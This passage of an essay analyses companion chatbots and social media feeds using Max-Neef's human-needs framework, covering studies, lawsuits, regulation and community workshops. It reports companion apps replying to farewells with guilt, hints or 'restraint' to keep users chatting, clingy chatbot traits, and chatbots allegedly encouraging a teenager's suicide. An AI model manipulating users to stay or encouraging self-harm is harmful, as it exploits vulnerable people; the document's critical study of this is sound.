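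De Freitas also criticises the panel for having no comparison without AI. A lonely person who turned to television or late-night gaming instead might have become just as isolated, in which case the chatbot would be no worse than other solitary pastimes. The same doubt applies to *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, in which people who chose to use a chatbot more had worse outcomes whichever version the researchers gave them.

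This panel also had heavy dropout, and only 979 people, or 46%, completed all four surveys, according to Hedrih. Neither panel gives much support for calling chatbots violators of the need for affection. In one, people's broader sense of connection did not clearly fall, and in the other, the link between heavy use and time with people was weak and may not have been causal.

### Longer panels on social media

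Researchers have followed social media users for longer, and their results suggest how the evidence on chatbots might develop. In an early study of home internet use, Robert Kraut (also one of Zhang's co-authors) and his colleagues followed 169 people during their first year or two online. *Internet Paradox* (1998) reported that heavier users talked less with their families and became slightly lonelier and more depressed. When the researchers returned to many of the same people for *Internet Paradox Revisited* (2002), most of the harm had disappeared. The people may have adapted, or the internet may have become more useful once their friends were on it.

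The later panel studies of social media have mixed results. Holly Shakya and Nicholas Christakis (2017), in *Association of Facebook Use With Compromised Well-Being*, combined three yearly surveys of 5,208 American adults with Facebook's own records of what many of them did on the site, so they didn't have to rely on those people's memory of their use. Those who clicked more links and liked more posts tended to report slightly worse mental health later, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Time with friends in person was associated with better well-being.

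In *Social media's enduring effect on adolescent life satisfaction*, Amy Orben, Tobias Dienlin and Andrew Przybylski (2019) used yearly data on more than 12,000 British children aged 10 to 15. They compared each child's answers across years, which removes the influence of lasting differences between children, such as shyness. The links between social media use and life satisfaction were tiny, ran in both directions and appeared mainly among girls.

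These panels suggest that social media use does the average person little harm over a year or two. Like the experiments in which people quit a platform, they can't separate the effect of the feed's ranking from that of messages from friends. Well-being scores are also a poor measure of participation or understanding.

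## Audits of product design and the record of harm

Users' average well-being over a year doesn't show how a product keeps people using it, or what happens to the few it may harm badly. Researchers can study how products keep people using them by testing the products directly. Much of the evidence on severe harm comes from lawsuits and official investigations, in which accusations often come years before any finding.

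### Saying goodbye to a companion

People who freely start using a product may still find it hard to stop. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how companion apps reply when a user tries to leave. They first checked whether users say goodbye to chatbots, since anyone can just close the app. In three collections of conversations, between 11.5% and 23% included a farewell, and among the longest conversations, more than half did.

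The researchers then audited six popular apps. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times with each app, and two people judged whether each reply used emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving.

| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% |
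| Talkie | 114 | 57% |
| Replika | 62 | 31% |
| Character.AI | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish would lower it to 31%. Flourish is a wellness app whose maker is a public benefit corporation, a company that commits to a public purpose as well as profit. Its result shows that a companion app can let users leave, although one app isn't enough to show that the maker's legal form is the reason.

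Four exchanges are too few for a relationship to develop, so this seems to be how the apps normally reply. The audit can't show that the companies intended these replies. They could come from the training data, since language models learn from fiction and forums full of possessive lovers, or from users, who write many of the characters on apps such as Character.AI.

To test whether the manipulative replies keep people in the chat, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for fifteen minutes and then send a scripted goodbye. The chatbot answered with either an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. People could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

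| Tactic | Reply in the experiment | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Seconds people stayed | Messages they sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | wishes the user a calm and peaceful day | – | 16 | 0.2 |
| Hinting at something to come | has "one more thing" to say | 16% | 98 | 3.6 |
| Restraint | grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 13% | 63 | 1.6 |
| Pressure to answer | complains of not getting an answer | 20% | 55 | 1.5 |
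| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 | 1.0 |
| Emotional neglect | claims to exist only for the user | 21% | 42 | 0.9 |

The audit also found a sixth tactic, carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye, in 3% of the manipulative replies. The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies contained more than one tactic.

The paper reports that these replies raised engagement "by up to 14×", but that figure is for messages. Time spent rose about sixfold at most, from 16 seconds to 98. If Marta lost the extra 82 seconds every night, she would lose about eight hours in a year, and she would probably stop responding to the hint long before then. Farewell messages alone are therefore unlikely to make anyone give up a choir.

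The findings are more informative about why people stay. The researchers read in full 250 conversations that continued after the manipulative reply. In these, 75% of users repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely, as if to spare the chatbot's feelings. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed for the hint, and anger helped explain the extra messages after every tactic, since some people stayed to tell the chatbot off, but enjoyment explained neither. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint raised curiosity by about 17 points out of 100 and left enjoyment unchanged. It worked as well after a five-minute conversation as after a fifteen-minute one.

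Guilt did not explain the results either, which counts against the theory that companions keep people using them by seeming to need their care. But this was a poor test of the theory, because people feel guilty mainly towards those they are close to, and the participants had known the companion for only fifteen minutes.

The tactics that companies have most reason to use may be the ones users notice least. In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of these endings and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. Ratings averaged 74 out of 100 after the restraint message, 46 after a neutral one, and 43 after the hint, which had kept people longest. A company that tested its messages for both engagement and complaints would choose the hint. The five companies don't seem to have run such tests, since the most common tactic in the audit was among the weakest at keeping people from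 leaving. This is a modest reason to think that much of this behaviour came from the models and characters rather than careful design.

### How a design choice could lead to harm

A company can be responsible for a harmful trait it didn't intend. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) traces how the way a company builds or sells a companion produces a trait, and how that trait then harms people. The paper examines four traits in detail and mentions fourteen others.

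One of the four is clinginess, which they call high attachment anxiety. The model's training text contains plenty of examples of it, and a company that trains its chatbot for engagement will favour whatever replies make people stay, which may include clingy ones. A user may then see less of her friends to avoid upsetting the companion, or wear herself out reassuring it.

Some users ask for possessive companions. Character.AI has hosted a character called "possessive boyfriend", and a designer may see no reason to refuse people what they choose. Knox and colleagues compare such a designer to someone who gives a cigarette to a person who wants one now but also wants to stop smoking. This is the same conflict between impulsive and reflective selves as in the model of the feed.

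They present these chains as hypotheses, and the evidence covers only part of this one. The audit found clingy replies in popular apps, and the experiments showed that such replies make people stay longer. Nobody has tested whether clingy replies lead users to lose friends. The four-week trial of relationship-seeking chatbots found no loss of social health, but those chatbots may not have acted jealous.

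A second trait is that the relationship has no natural end. Friends may drift apart or move abroad, but a companion can last as long as the company runs it, and the company has little reason to suggest stopping. One Replika user described avoiding the companion for a day after realising that nobody would be there for "her" if the user could no longer log in. Designers could write a better ending, as they did for some Tamagotchis, digital pets of the 1990s that grew up, found a partner and left home instead of dying.

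Knox and colleagues define harm more broadly than Max-Neef defines a violator. In their view, a companion harms a person if she is worse off than she would have been without it or with a more responsibly designed one. Suppose Marta's loneliness is 6 with her chatbot, but would have been 7 without it and 4 with a better one. The chatbot has harmed her by their definition, although it has helped her a little. It isn't a violator in Max-Neef's sense, because it has not destroyed her chance of finding affection.

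### When the company changes the companion

Relationships with companions can also end too abruptly. In February 2023, Replika's owner removed the app's erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. Adults outside Italy lost it too, and some felt rejected by the change. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced the model behind ChatGPT with GPT-5, which many users found colder.

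*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in which De Freitas and his colleagues analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, covering the thirty days before and after each change. Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". About 20% of the posts expressing this kind of loss on the Replika forum, and 15% on the ChatGPT forum, also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

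Customers often complain about unpopular updates, so a rise in negative posts doesn't prove grief. The references to losing someone are harder to explain as ordinary complaints, and De Freitas reports that users who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to write about poor mental health and wanting the old version back. However, the forums attract unusually committed users, and satisfied users may have posted less after the change. The researchers also analyzed only what people wrote and did not assess their health.

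Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026) found similar reactions in *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a review of fourteen studies of people whose companions had changed or disappeared. Some users exported their conversations and tried to rebuild the companion on another platform, while others refused to talk to any chatbot again. Their grief was often lonely, because people around them didn't regard the loss as real. It can also be hard to know what to mourn, because a companion that seems dead to its user may still be there to talk to under the same name (*"Death" of a Chatbot*, 2026).

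According to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*, thousands of people protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI brought the old model back as an option before setting 13 February 2026 as the date for its final shutdown. Knox and colleagues also worry about such protests, because people who feel protective towards a chatbot may resist switching it off even when it is dangerous.

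The grief doesn't show whether the chatbot had met the need for affection. The student whose parents paid his classmates to eat with him would also be upset if the lunches stopped. But the grief is relevant to whether people can keep meeting that need. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, finds that users on company platforms don't control basic features of their companions. A friend may also change or leave, but a company's decision can affect a million people at once. Someone who relies on a companion for most of her affection can lose that affection through a business decision she had no say in, even if the companion was good for her.

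### Autoplay, endless scrolling and rabbit holes

A feed's layout can make it easier to continue than to stop. Endless scrolling removes the bottom of the page, which used to give people a chance to leave, and autoplay starts the next video unless the viewer prevents it. In the chip-eating model, people now get that chance only when an item doesn't appeal to them.

In February 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, issued preliminary findings that TikTok's design breached the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, according to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The Commission argued that constantly rewarding users with new videos can push them into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and promised to fight them.

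The Commission issued further findings on the protection of minors in July and on the recommendations themselves in November. The November finding, in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, concerns "rabbit holes". The more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of that kind the feed recommends, including videos about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission considers this a danger to mental health, especially for minors and vulnerable adults. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials believe this is the first enforcement action anywhere to challenge engagement-based recommendation directly.

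These findings are not final. TikTok can examine the evidence and respond, and it could face a fine of up to 6% of its global annual turnover if the Commission confirms a breach. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) describes the two duties at issue in the November case. A large platform must assess the risks its design creates and take reasonable and effective steps to reduce them. Even a final decision against TikTok would not necessarily show how many users it harmed, because a company can fail in both duties without anyone having measured that.

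A Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that a judge refused to overturn the verdict. Meta then appealed, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

This verdict is a finding rather than an allegation, but it concerns only one user. Jurors in a civil case decide what is more likely than not, based on the evidence the two sides present. The verdict is consistent with the small average effects in the quitting experiments, since a product can seriously harm one child in a thousand and barely change the average.

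### Deaths, lawsuits and new laws

The most serious accusations against companion chatbots concern young people who killed themselves. In the best-known case, a fourteen-year-old boy in Florida had grown close to a Character.AI chatbot. Knox and colleagues, who rely on press reports, write that he became more isolated from other people as the relationship grew more intense, and that he died shortly after the chatbot asked him to "come home". His mother sued the company in 2024, and in May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her case to proceed. In January 2026, before any court had ruled on what caused the boy's death, Character.AI and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle her case and several similar ones.

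In August 2025, the parents of a sixteen-year-old boy in California sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility. Another suit alleged that a Character.AI chatbot hinted to a teenager that he should kill his parents.

Families in these cases can argue that the company designed the chatbot carelessly, released a defective product or failed to warn users. Knox and colleagues expected families to struggle because makers of video games and social media had defeated many similar claims by arguing that the user was already troubled, that nobody could have foreseen the result or that the risk was obvious. The Los Angeles verdict suggests that these defences have become less reliable, at least for feeds.

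American law also offers much less recourse for purely emotional injuries. A man whose companion chatbot gradually separated him from his friends would be unlikely to win damages for his loneliness. Court records will therefore contain the most extreme cases and very few of the ordinary losses that matter for most of Max-Neef's labels.

It is hard to establish what the chatbot caused in any of these cases, because a boy who is becoming depressed may both withdraw from his family and confide in a chatbot. Chatbots also have so many users that some will be in crisis at any time. *AI in Psychotherapy* cites an OpenAI estimate from October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 900 million weekly users, that would be about 1.35 million people. The figure measures how many people in distress use ChatGPT, not how many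 it has harmed. With so many people in distress using it, even slightly better or worse responses could affect many of them.

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a survey of 283 people with mental health problems about their use of companion chatbots. Respondents reported harms including attempts to manipulate or control them, social withdrawal and the reinforcement of false beliefs. As with the students who credited Replika with halting their suicidal thoughts, nobody can observe what would have happened without the chatbot.

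Official bodies have mostly gathered information or set rules. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test for and limit harm to children. The inquiry was not an accusation of wrongdoing. Advocacy groups had separately complained to the commission that Replika overwhelms new users with declarations of love, a tactic that abusive partners also use. Italy went further in 2025 and fined Replika's owner five million euros, but the fine was for breaches of data protection law, not for causing loneliness.

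New York and California have passed laws specifically about companion chatbots, which took effect in November 2025 and January 2026 respectively. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to make clear that the companion isn't human. California also requires reminders to take a break, at least every three hours, for users the company knows are minors. These cautious measures address deception and emergencies, but they don't limit how endearing a company can make its companion.

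China's rules, which came into force on 15 July 2026, cover the relationship between user and chatbot. They forbid companies to indulge users excessively, induce emotional dependence or damage users' real relationships. They also ban virtual partners and relatives for minors. On the same day, at least two major platforms shut down the companions that users had created, according to 凤凰网's feature *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover disappeared this summer", 2026).

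Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) describes a woman who runs a hotpot restaurant in Shandong and often works until nearly one in the morning. When she finished, she would tell her AI companion, Ai Rui. She had never mentioned the relationship to anyone. On their last evening, Ai Rui asked for her beef stew. She replied that she was on her way home, then saw a notice that the platform had deleted him. Other users in the article described an "emotional void".

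The rules may still be right despite the grief of users who lost a companion. People who have become dependent on something usually suffer when they lose it, and the rules may prevent others from becoming dependent. But the platforms could have let existing users wind down their relationships gradually. Nobody yet knows whether those who lost a companion have since found more company or less.

### Is "violator" ever the right word?

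On a strict reading of Max-Neef and colleagues, a violator must meet three conditions: others impose it, usually in the name of protection; it destroys the chance of satisfying the need it is supposed to satisfy; and it makes other needs harder to satisfy.

If the allegations about the Florida boy are true, the effects fit the definition of a violator as closely as any could, because he turned to a chatbot for affection, lost the affection he might have had from others, and then died, which ended his chance of meeting any need. It would seem odd to call censorship and bureaucracy violators but use a milder term for the chatbot. A child also chooses less freely than an adult. Nobody asked the boy whether he wanted a companion that would beg him to stay, and he couldn't be expected to know that a company may profit from his attachment.

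There is also a case against classing companion apps as violators. An arms race routinely does damage, because money that a government spends on weapons can't buy food, whereas suicide is a rare and terrible outcome for a companion app. Peanuts can kill a person with a severe allergy, but we wouldn't say that they destroy people's chance of meeting the need for subsistence. Some students credit companion apps with saving their lives. If these apps violated the need for affection, users' relationships should also show a general collapse, but the trials and year-long surveys didn't find one.

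Companies don't force these products on most people either. The farewell messages interfere with leaving, but users who received them still left within two minutes on average. This kind of manipulation is closer to the "advertising or other persuasion" through which pseudo-satisfiers reach people. Feeds and companions also don't usually promise protection, but this matters less because that promise appears in Max-Neef's examples and isn't part of his definition.

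Much of the disagreement disappears if the label applies to one person's use rather than to the whole product. A court or a doctor might reasonably conclude that a chatbot destroyed one boy's chance of meeting his need for affection, but that would not make Character.AI a violator for a woman who uses it to make up stories. The only remaining objection to calling it a violator in the boy's case would be that violators must be imposed on people, and a label based on effects does not need that condition.

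For most severe cases, "pseudo-satisfier" with a plain statement of the harm is more accurate than "violator". A pseudo-satisfier can also take away someone's chance of meeting the need, so a product can do great harm and still belong in that category. But the label doesn't cover damage to other needs, and it doesn't fit people who feel no satisfaction. A girl who looks for people as sad as she is, and whose feed then shows her little else, may feel worse with every video. If she also withdraws from her friends, the feed's effect on her is closer to that of a violator than a pseudo-satisfier. The Commission's findings describe how this could happen but don't include the number of users it has happened to.

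In one respect, the strict definition of a violator fits the Chinese shutdown better than it fits the apps, because the authorities and platforms imposed the shutdown in the name of protecting users. Whether it was a violator depends on its effects. It may have helped the restaurant owner if she now has more time for people. But if she has simply lost the only listener available at that hour, a measure meant to protect her has taken away some of the affection she had, or felt she had.

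A companion chatbot would meet all of Max-Neef's conditions for a violator if an institution used it to replace people, even if its replies were kind and honest and it didn't pressure users to keep talking. Suppose a care home stopped arranging visits because each resident now had a chatbot, and the residents could neither refuse the chatbot nor arrange visits themselves. The home would have imposed it on them in the name of their welfare. They would gradually lose the people who might have cared about them and, with those people, any part in life outside the building.

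## Group workshops that use Max-Neef's method

Max-Neef and colleagues thought that development aimed at people's needs could not come from the top down, so they designed a workshop in which a group judges what helps and harms its own needs. If a care home replaced visits with chatbots, for example, the residents would know better than anyone what they had lost.

### How a workshop runs

The book describes a two-day workshop for fifty people. On the first day they split into five groups of ten, and each group fills in a blank matrix of needs and satisfiers. They enter only things that stop people in their society from meeting their needs. Under participation, for example, a group might write "indifference" in the "being" column. The groups spend two hours on each of the four columns and discuss every entry before they write it down.

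That evening, volunteers merge the five matrices into one, leaving out repetitions and synonyms. The next day they cut it into nine strips, one for each need, and nine new groups take a strip each. Each group has to agree on the one or, occasionally, two most damaging entries in each of its four cells. These choices make up a much shorter matrix, which all fifty people then discuss.

If there is time, the participants repeat the process for the society they would like to live in. The organisers keep the first matrix out of sight, because people might otherwise just write the opposite of each entry. For example, a group that had complained about addictive feeds might ask for less addictive ones, even though what its members really want from an evening has nothing to do with feeds.

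Finally, the participants compare the two matrices and look for satisfiers that would lead from one to the other. Small groups can compete to find the most synergic satisfiers. For each proposal, they ask whether the community could provide it without outside help and whether it would serve one need or several.

This procedure assesses a society rather than a product. It uses "destroyer" loosely, for anything that gets in the way of a need, including attitudes such as apathy. So a group that wrote "TikTok" in the first matrix would not have shown that TikTok is a violator in the strict sense. The citizen forums in *Deliberating a Sustainable Welfare–Work Nexus* came closer to classifying satisfiers. Participants used the terms positive, negative and pseudo-satisfier to discuss how they currently meet their needs and how they could do so with less energy and less environmental harm. They then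 looked for satisfiers that could help people make the change.

### What groups have concluded

In early 1987, fifty senior university officials and academics from all over Colombia held a workshop in Bogotá. Their final list of the twelve most serious problems included aggressiveness, obedience, censorship, apathy and repressive institutions. Colombia was known for its violence, but the participants concluded from the list that the deeper problem was fear. If so, policies aimed only at violence might address the wrong problem and make things worse.

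"Fear" was not on the list, so this was an interpretation. The participants also couldn't tell whether fear caused the violence or resulted from it. Similarly, a group discussing chatbots might notice that the loneliest people they know use chatbots the most, but talking about it wouldn't tell them whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first.

About forty socially concerned business people and activists in Britain produced a much longer list. They named television, the telephone and "junk entertainment" among the obstacles to leisure, and computerisation and the "commercialization of caring" among the obstacles to affection. When they chose the most serious entries, they kept junk entertainment but dropped computerisation. The table gives some of the final choices made by the British group and two other groups.

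| | Britain | Sweden | La Paz, Mendoza (Argentina) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affection | family breakdown, alienation | fear of closeness, avoiding contact | selfishness, families separated by seasonal work |
| Participation | apathy, lack of communal spaces | powerlessness, rule by experts | isolation, ignorance of rights and duties |
| Understanding | prejudice, fast pace of change | prejudice, fragmentation | authoritarianism, poor communication |

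Max-Neef thought the British matrix described a society that fails to communicate and the Swedish one a society of lonely people. Readers can easily find such patterns in a few dozen short entries, and forty activists aren't representative of Britain. The Argentine workshop involved a broader group of two hundred citizens from the poorest municipality in the province.

The groups mostly blamed working patterns, a lack of places to meet, remote institutions and people's attitudes, and none of the entries in the table is a piece of technology. Some of these problems came up again when a later researcher used the method to study digital tools.

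### When digital tools help: the Oslo workshops

In *Applying the fundamental human needs approach to sustainable consumption corridors*, Guillen-Royo (2020) used workshops at the University of Oslo to examine information and communication technologies. A consumption corridor is the range between the minimum people need for a good life and the maximum that still protects the environment and other people's chances of living well. Guillen-Royo therefore asked whether digital tools meet needs and what place they should have in a sustainable society.

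It found that these tools can help people meet their needs sustainably if society already has certain synergic satisfiers, such as shorter working weeks, non-commercial meeting places, simple lifestyles and direct participation in local policy-making. According to Guillen-Royo, these conditions also help minimum and maximum standards for technology use emerge.

Earlier examples suggest why the conditions might matter. The restaurant owner in Shandong who confided in her AI companion often worked until nearly one in the morning, when few friends would be awake to answer a message. With shorter hours, she could use the same phone to arrange to see them. The woman who argues online about a planned road would get more out of arguing if residents had a direct say in the decision. Two people who meet in a Facebook group about old motorcycles can become friends more easily if they have somewhere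 free to meet in person.

Such places may be getting harder to find. *Loneliness in the Age of AI Companions* (de Sequeira and Lin, 2026), a study of young Canadians, reports that ticket prices for events in Canada rose by 37% between 2019 and 2025, and that seeing a friend often means buying a drink or a meal. It also describes Timeleft, a service that arranges dinners for six strangers, who pay both to be matched and for their food.

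If the Oslo finding is right, the correct label for an app could depend on where people use it. A neighbourhood messaging group might be a synergic satisfier of participation in a town where residents help set the budget, but where officials ignore residents, it might only make them feel that they have a say.

However, the finding describes what could happen under conditions that workshop participants identified as desirable, not a measured effect of technology. People with free time, places to meet and a say in local decisions would probably be less lonely and more active even without an app. To find out what the technology adds, researchers could introduce the same tool in similar towns with and without a free meeting place, and compare recipients in each type of town with residents who didn't receive it.

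The study also appeared more than two years before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and its conditions may work differently for companion chatbots. When a person's friends have more time to reply, a messaging app becomes more useful and a companion chatbot less so. Shorter working weeks might therefore help chatbot users mainly by giving them less reason to use a chatbot.

### Young Canadians and AI companions

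De Sequeira and Lin studied companion chatbots for a master's project at OCAD University in Toronto. They surveyed 42 Canadian adults from Generation Z, which they define as people born between 1997 and 2012, and interviewed eight experts. They also held one workshop with five young people and another with two. In the first, they asked participants what kind of society they wanted, a question similar to one in Max-Neef's method, but neither workshop followed his procedure.

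In January 2026, the five participants considered three imaginary headlines: the Canadian government recommends at least an hour a day of socialising in person, AI has replaced 80% of jobs, and one marriage in ten is between a human and a realistic AI humanoid. All five preferred the headline about socialising and strongly rejected the one about marriage. They said that AI does only what its user wants, so a relationship with it lacks the mutual effort they valued between people.

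The survey results were similar. Most respondents doubted that chatbots could solve loneliness and preferred human connection, even though 80% of participants felt lonely at least sometimes.

The participants' rejection of AI as a main source of connection shows more about the future they want than about the products people use now. Someone could object to marrying a humanoid and still think that talking to Replika for twenty minutes before bed helps a lonely neighbour.

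The respondents who had used AI for therapy or companionship were much more positive. They made up 20% of the 42 people surveyed, and 86% of them, only six or seven people, said that it often or always met their needs. One respondent used a chatbot as an adviser and therapist but called having an AI friend "the creepiest thing ever". This respondent evidently saw the chatbot as a tool for solving problems, and might have resented being asked whether it provided affection.

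Some workshop participants also said they would think less of a friend who had a relationship with an AI companion, because the relationship would show a preference for partners who always agree. This suggests another way using a companion could reduce a person's chance of finding affection. A man's friends might withdraw when they found out about his chatbot, even if it had never discouraged him from seeing them. A researcher would record that he lost friends after he started using it, but their disapproval would be part of the cause.

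De Sequeira and Lin trace loneliness to social conditions, such as the loss of affordable places to meet, but think individuals are the most immediate place to start. They suggest that a lonely person accept the feeling, work out what she wants, try one small step towards it and reflect on how it went. She can do this tonight, whereas a shorter working week may take years of campaigning. But the step she chooses may not be possible if, for example, her community centre has closed.

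### Who should decide on the label

Workshops partly answer the charge of paternalism, because the people who live with a satisfier help to judge it. They can explain what they were looking for and what else they had tried. They can also propose alternatives that would not come up in a comparison between two chatbots. *Testing the quality of transformative science methods* (Spiering and del Valle Barrera, 2021) describes a Peruvian project whose participants went on to set up an organic vegetable garden and a school for parents.

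But a group can be paternalistic towards its own members. If nine people in a group of ten think chatbot companions are pathetic, the tenth may not mention that she has one, and the group will reach a consensus without considering her experience. De Sequeira and Lin had participants fill in their workbooks privately to reduce this kind of pressure. Spiering and del Valle Barrera observed silence and discomfort in their workshops when the discussion turned personal.

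Organisers also influence the workshops. Spiering and del Valle Barrera, who ran eighteen workshops between 2014 and 2019, acknowledge that in the two projects they examine, the researchers helped select participants, introduced the theory, led discussions and helped compile the results. Experts remain part of the process because the method is complex enough to need trained facilitators. An Australian project hired an outside facilitator to limit the researcher's influence.

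The groups are usually small and made up of volunteers. *Towards Sustainable Transport Practices in a Coastal Community in Norway* (Guillén-Royo, Temesgen and Vangelsten, 2023) describes a workshop in the Lofoten Islands with fourteen participants. For *Sustainable development in times of economic crisis* (Guillen-Royo, Guardiola and Garcia-Quero), 129 people in Granada, Spain, completed a questionnaire, but only sixteen agreed to attend workshops. The sixteen were close to the whole sample in age, education and happiness, but 88% of them were unemployed, compared with 52% of the sample. Volunteers may therefore be unusual in the way that matters most, even if they are fairly typical in others. De Sequeira and Lin recruited mainly through colleges and universities, where young people have more chances to meet others than most people their age.

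Even a large workshop might agree on the wrong label for a feed or chatbot, because participants can't see some of its effects. Users of the Chinese video app had no way of knowing that a bedtime reminder had changed what the system recommended to them. People who received flattering advice often considered it objective.

It therefore makes sense to divide the work between users and researchers. Users should say which need they bring to a product, what they have given up for it and what they would accept instead. Researchers should estimate the product's effects over months, using comparison groups and, where possible, the company's data. If the two disagree, each should have to respond to the other's evidence. A user can't overrule a well-measured loss of knowledge by saying that she feels informed. Researchers still need her account to judge whether the friends she stopped seeing were good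 for her.

### What heavy users would add

People who rarely use companion chatbots can explain why they don't want one, but they may not know what could replace chatbots for those who use them. A group of students might suggest a free neighbourhood café, but a restaurant owner could point out that it would be closed when she finished work. Stairs would keep a housebound woman of eighty-eight from getting there, and she could join the discussion only if the organisers came to her or let her take part by phone.

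Heavy users could also identify the features that help or harm them. In the workshops Tosca describes in *Utopian Social Media*, regular social media users discussed what bothered them about it and proposed alternatives. Users of companion chatbots might ask for one that doesn't protest when they leave, or one whose personality the company can't suddenly change.

Someone who depends on a companion chatbot has reason to defend it, so the workshop should also include people who have given one up, as well as users' friends and relatives. Heavy users could meet separately at first, so they wouldn't have to explain themselves to people who find them creepy. After all the participants had filled in their matrices, a researcher could show them the results of the long trials and ask whether they wanted to change any entries.

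The organisers should also plan a follow-up. Spiering and del Valle Barrera point out that the original method has no stage for checking results, and they cite Guillen-Royo's warning that one-off workshops can leave people feeling less able to change things. In one of their versions, participants decide who will do what and by when, and answer a survey later. A group of companion chatbot users could agree to try a weekly supper together for two months, then meet again to compare how lonely they had been and whether they still wanted the chatbot on the other nights.
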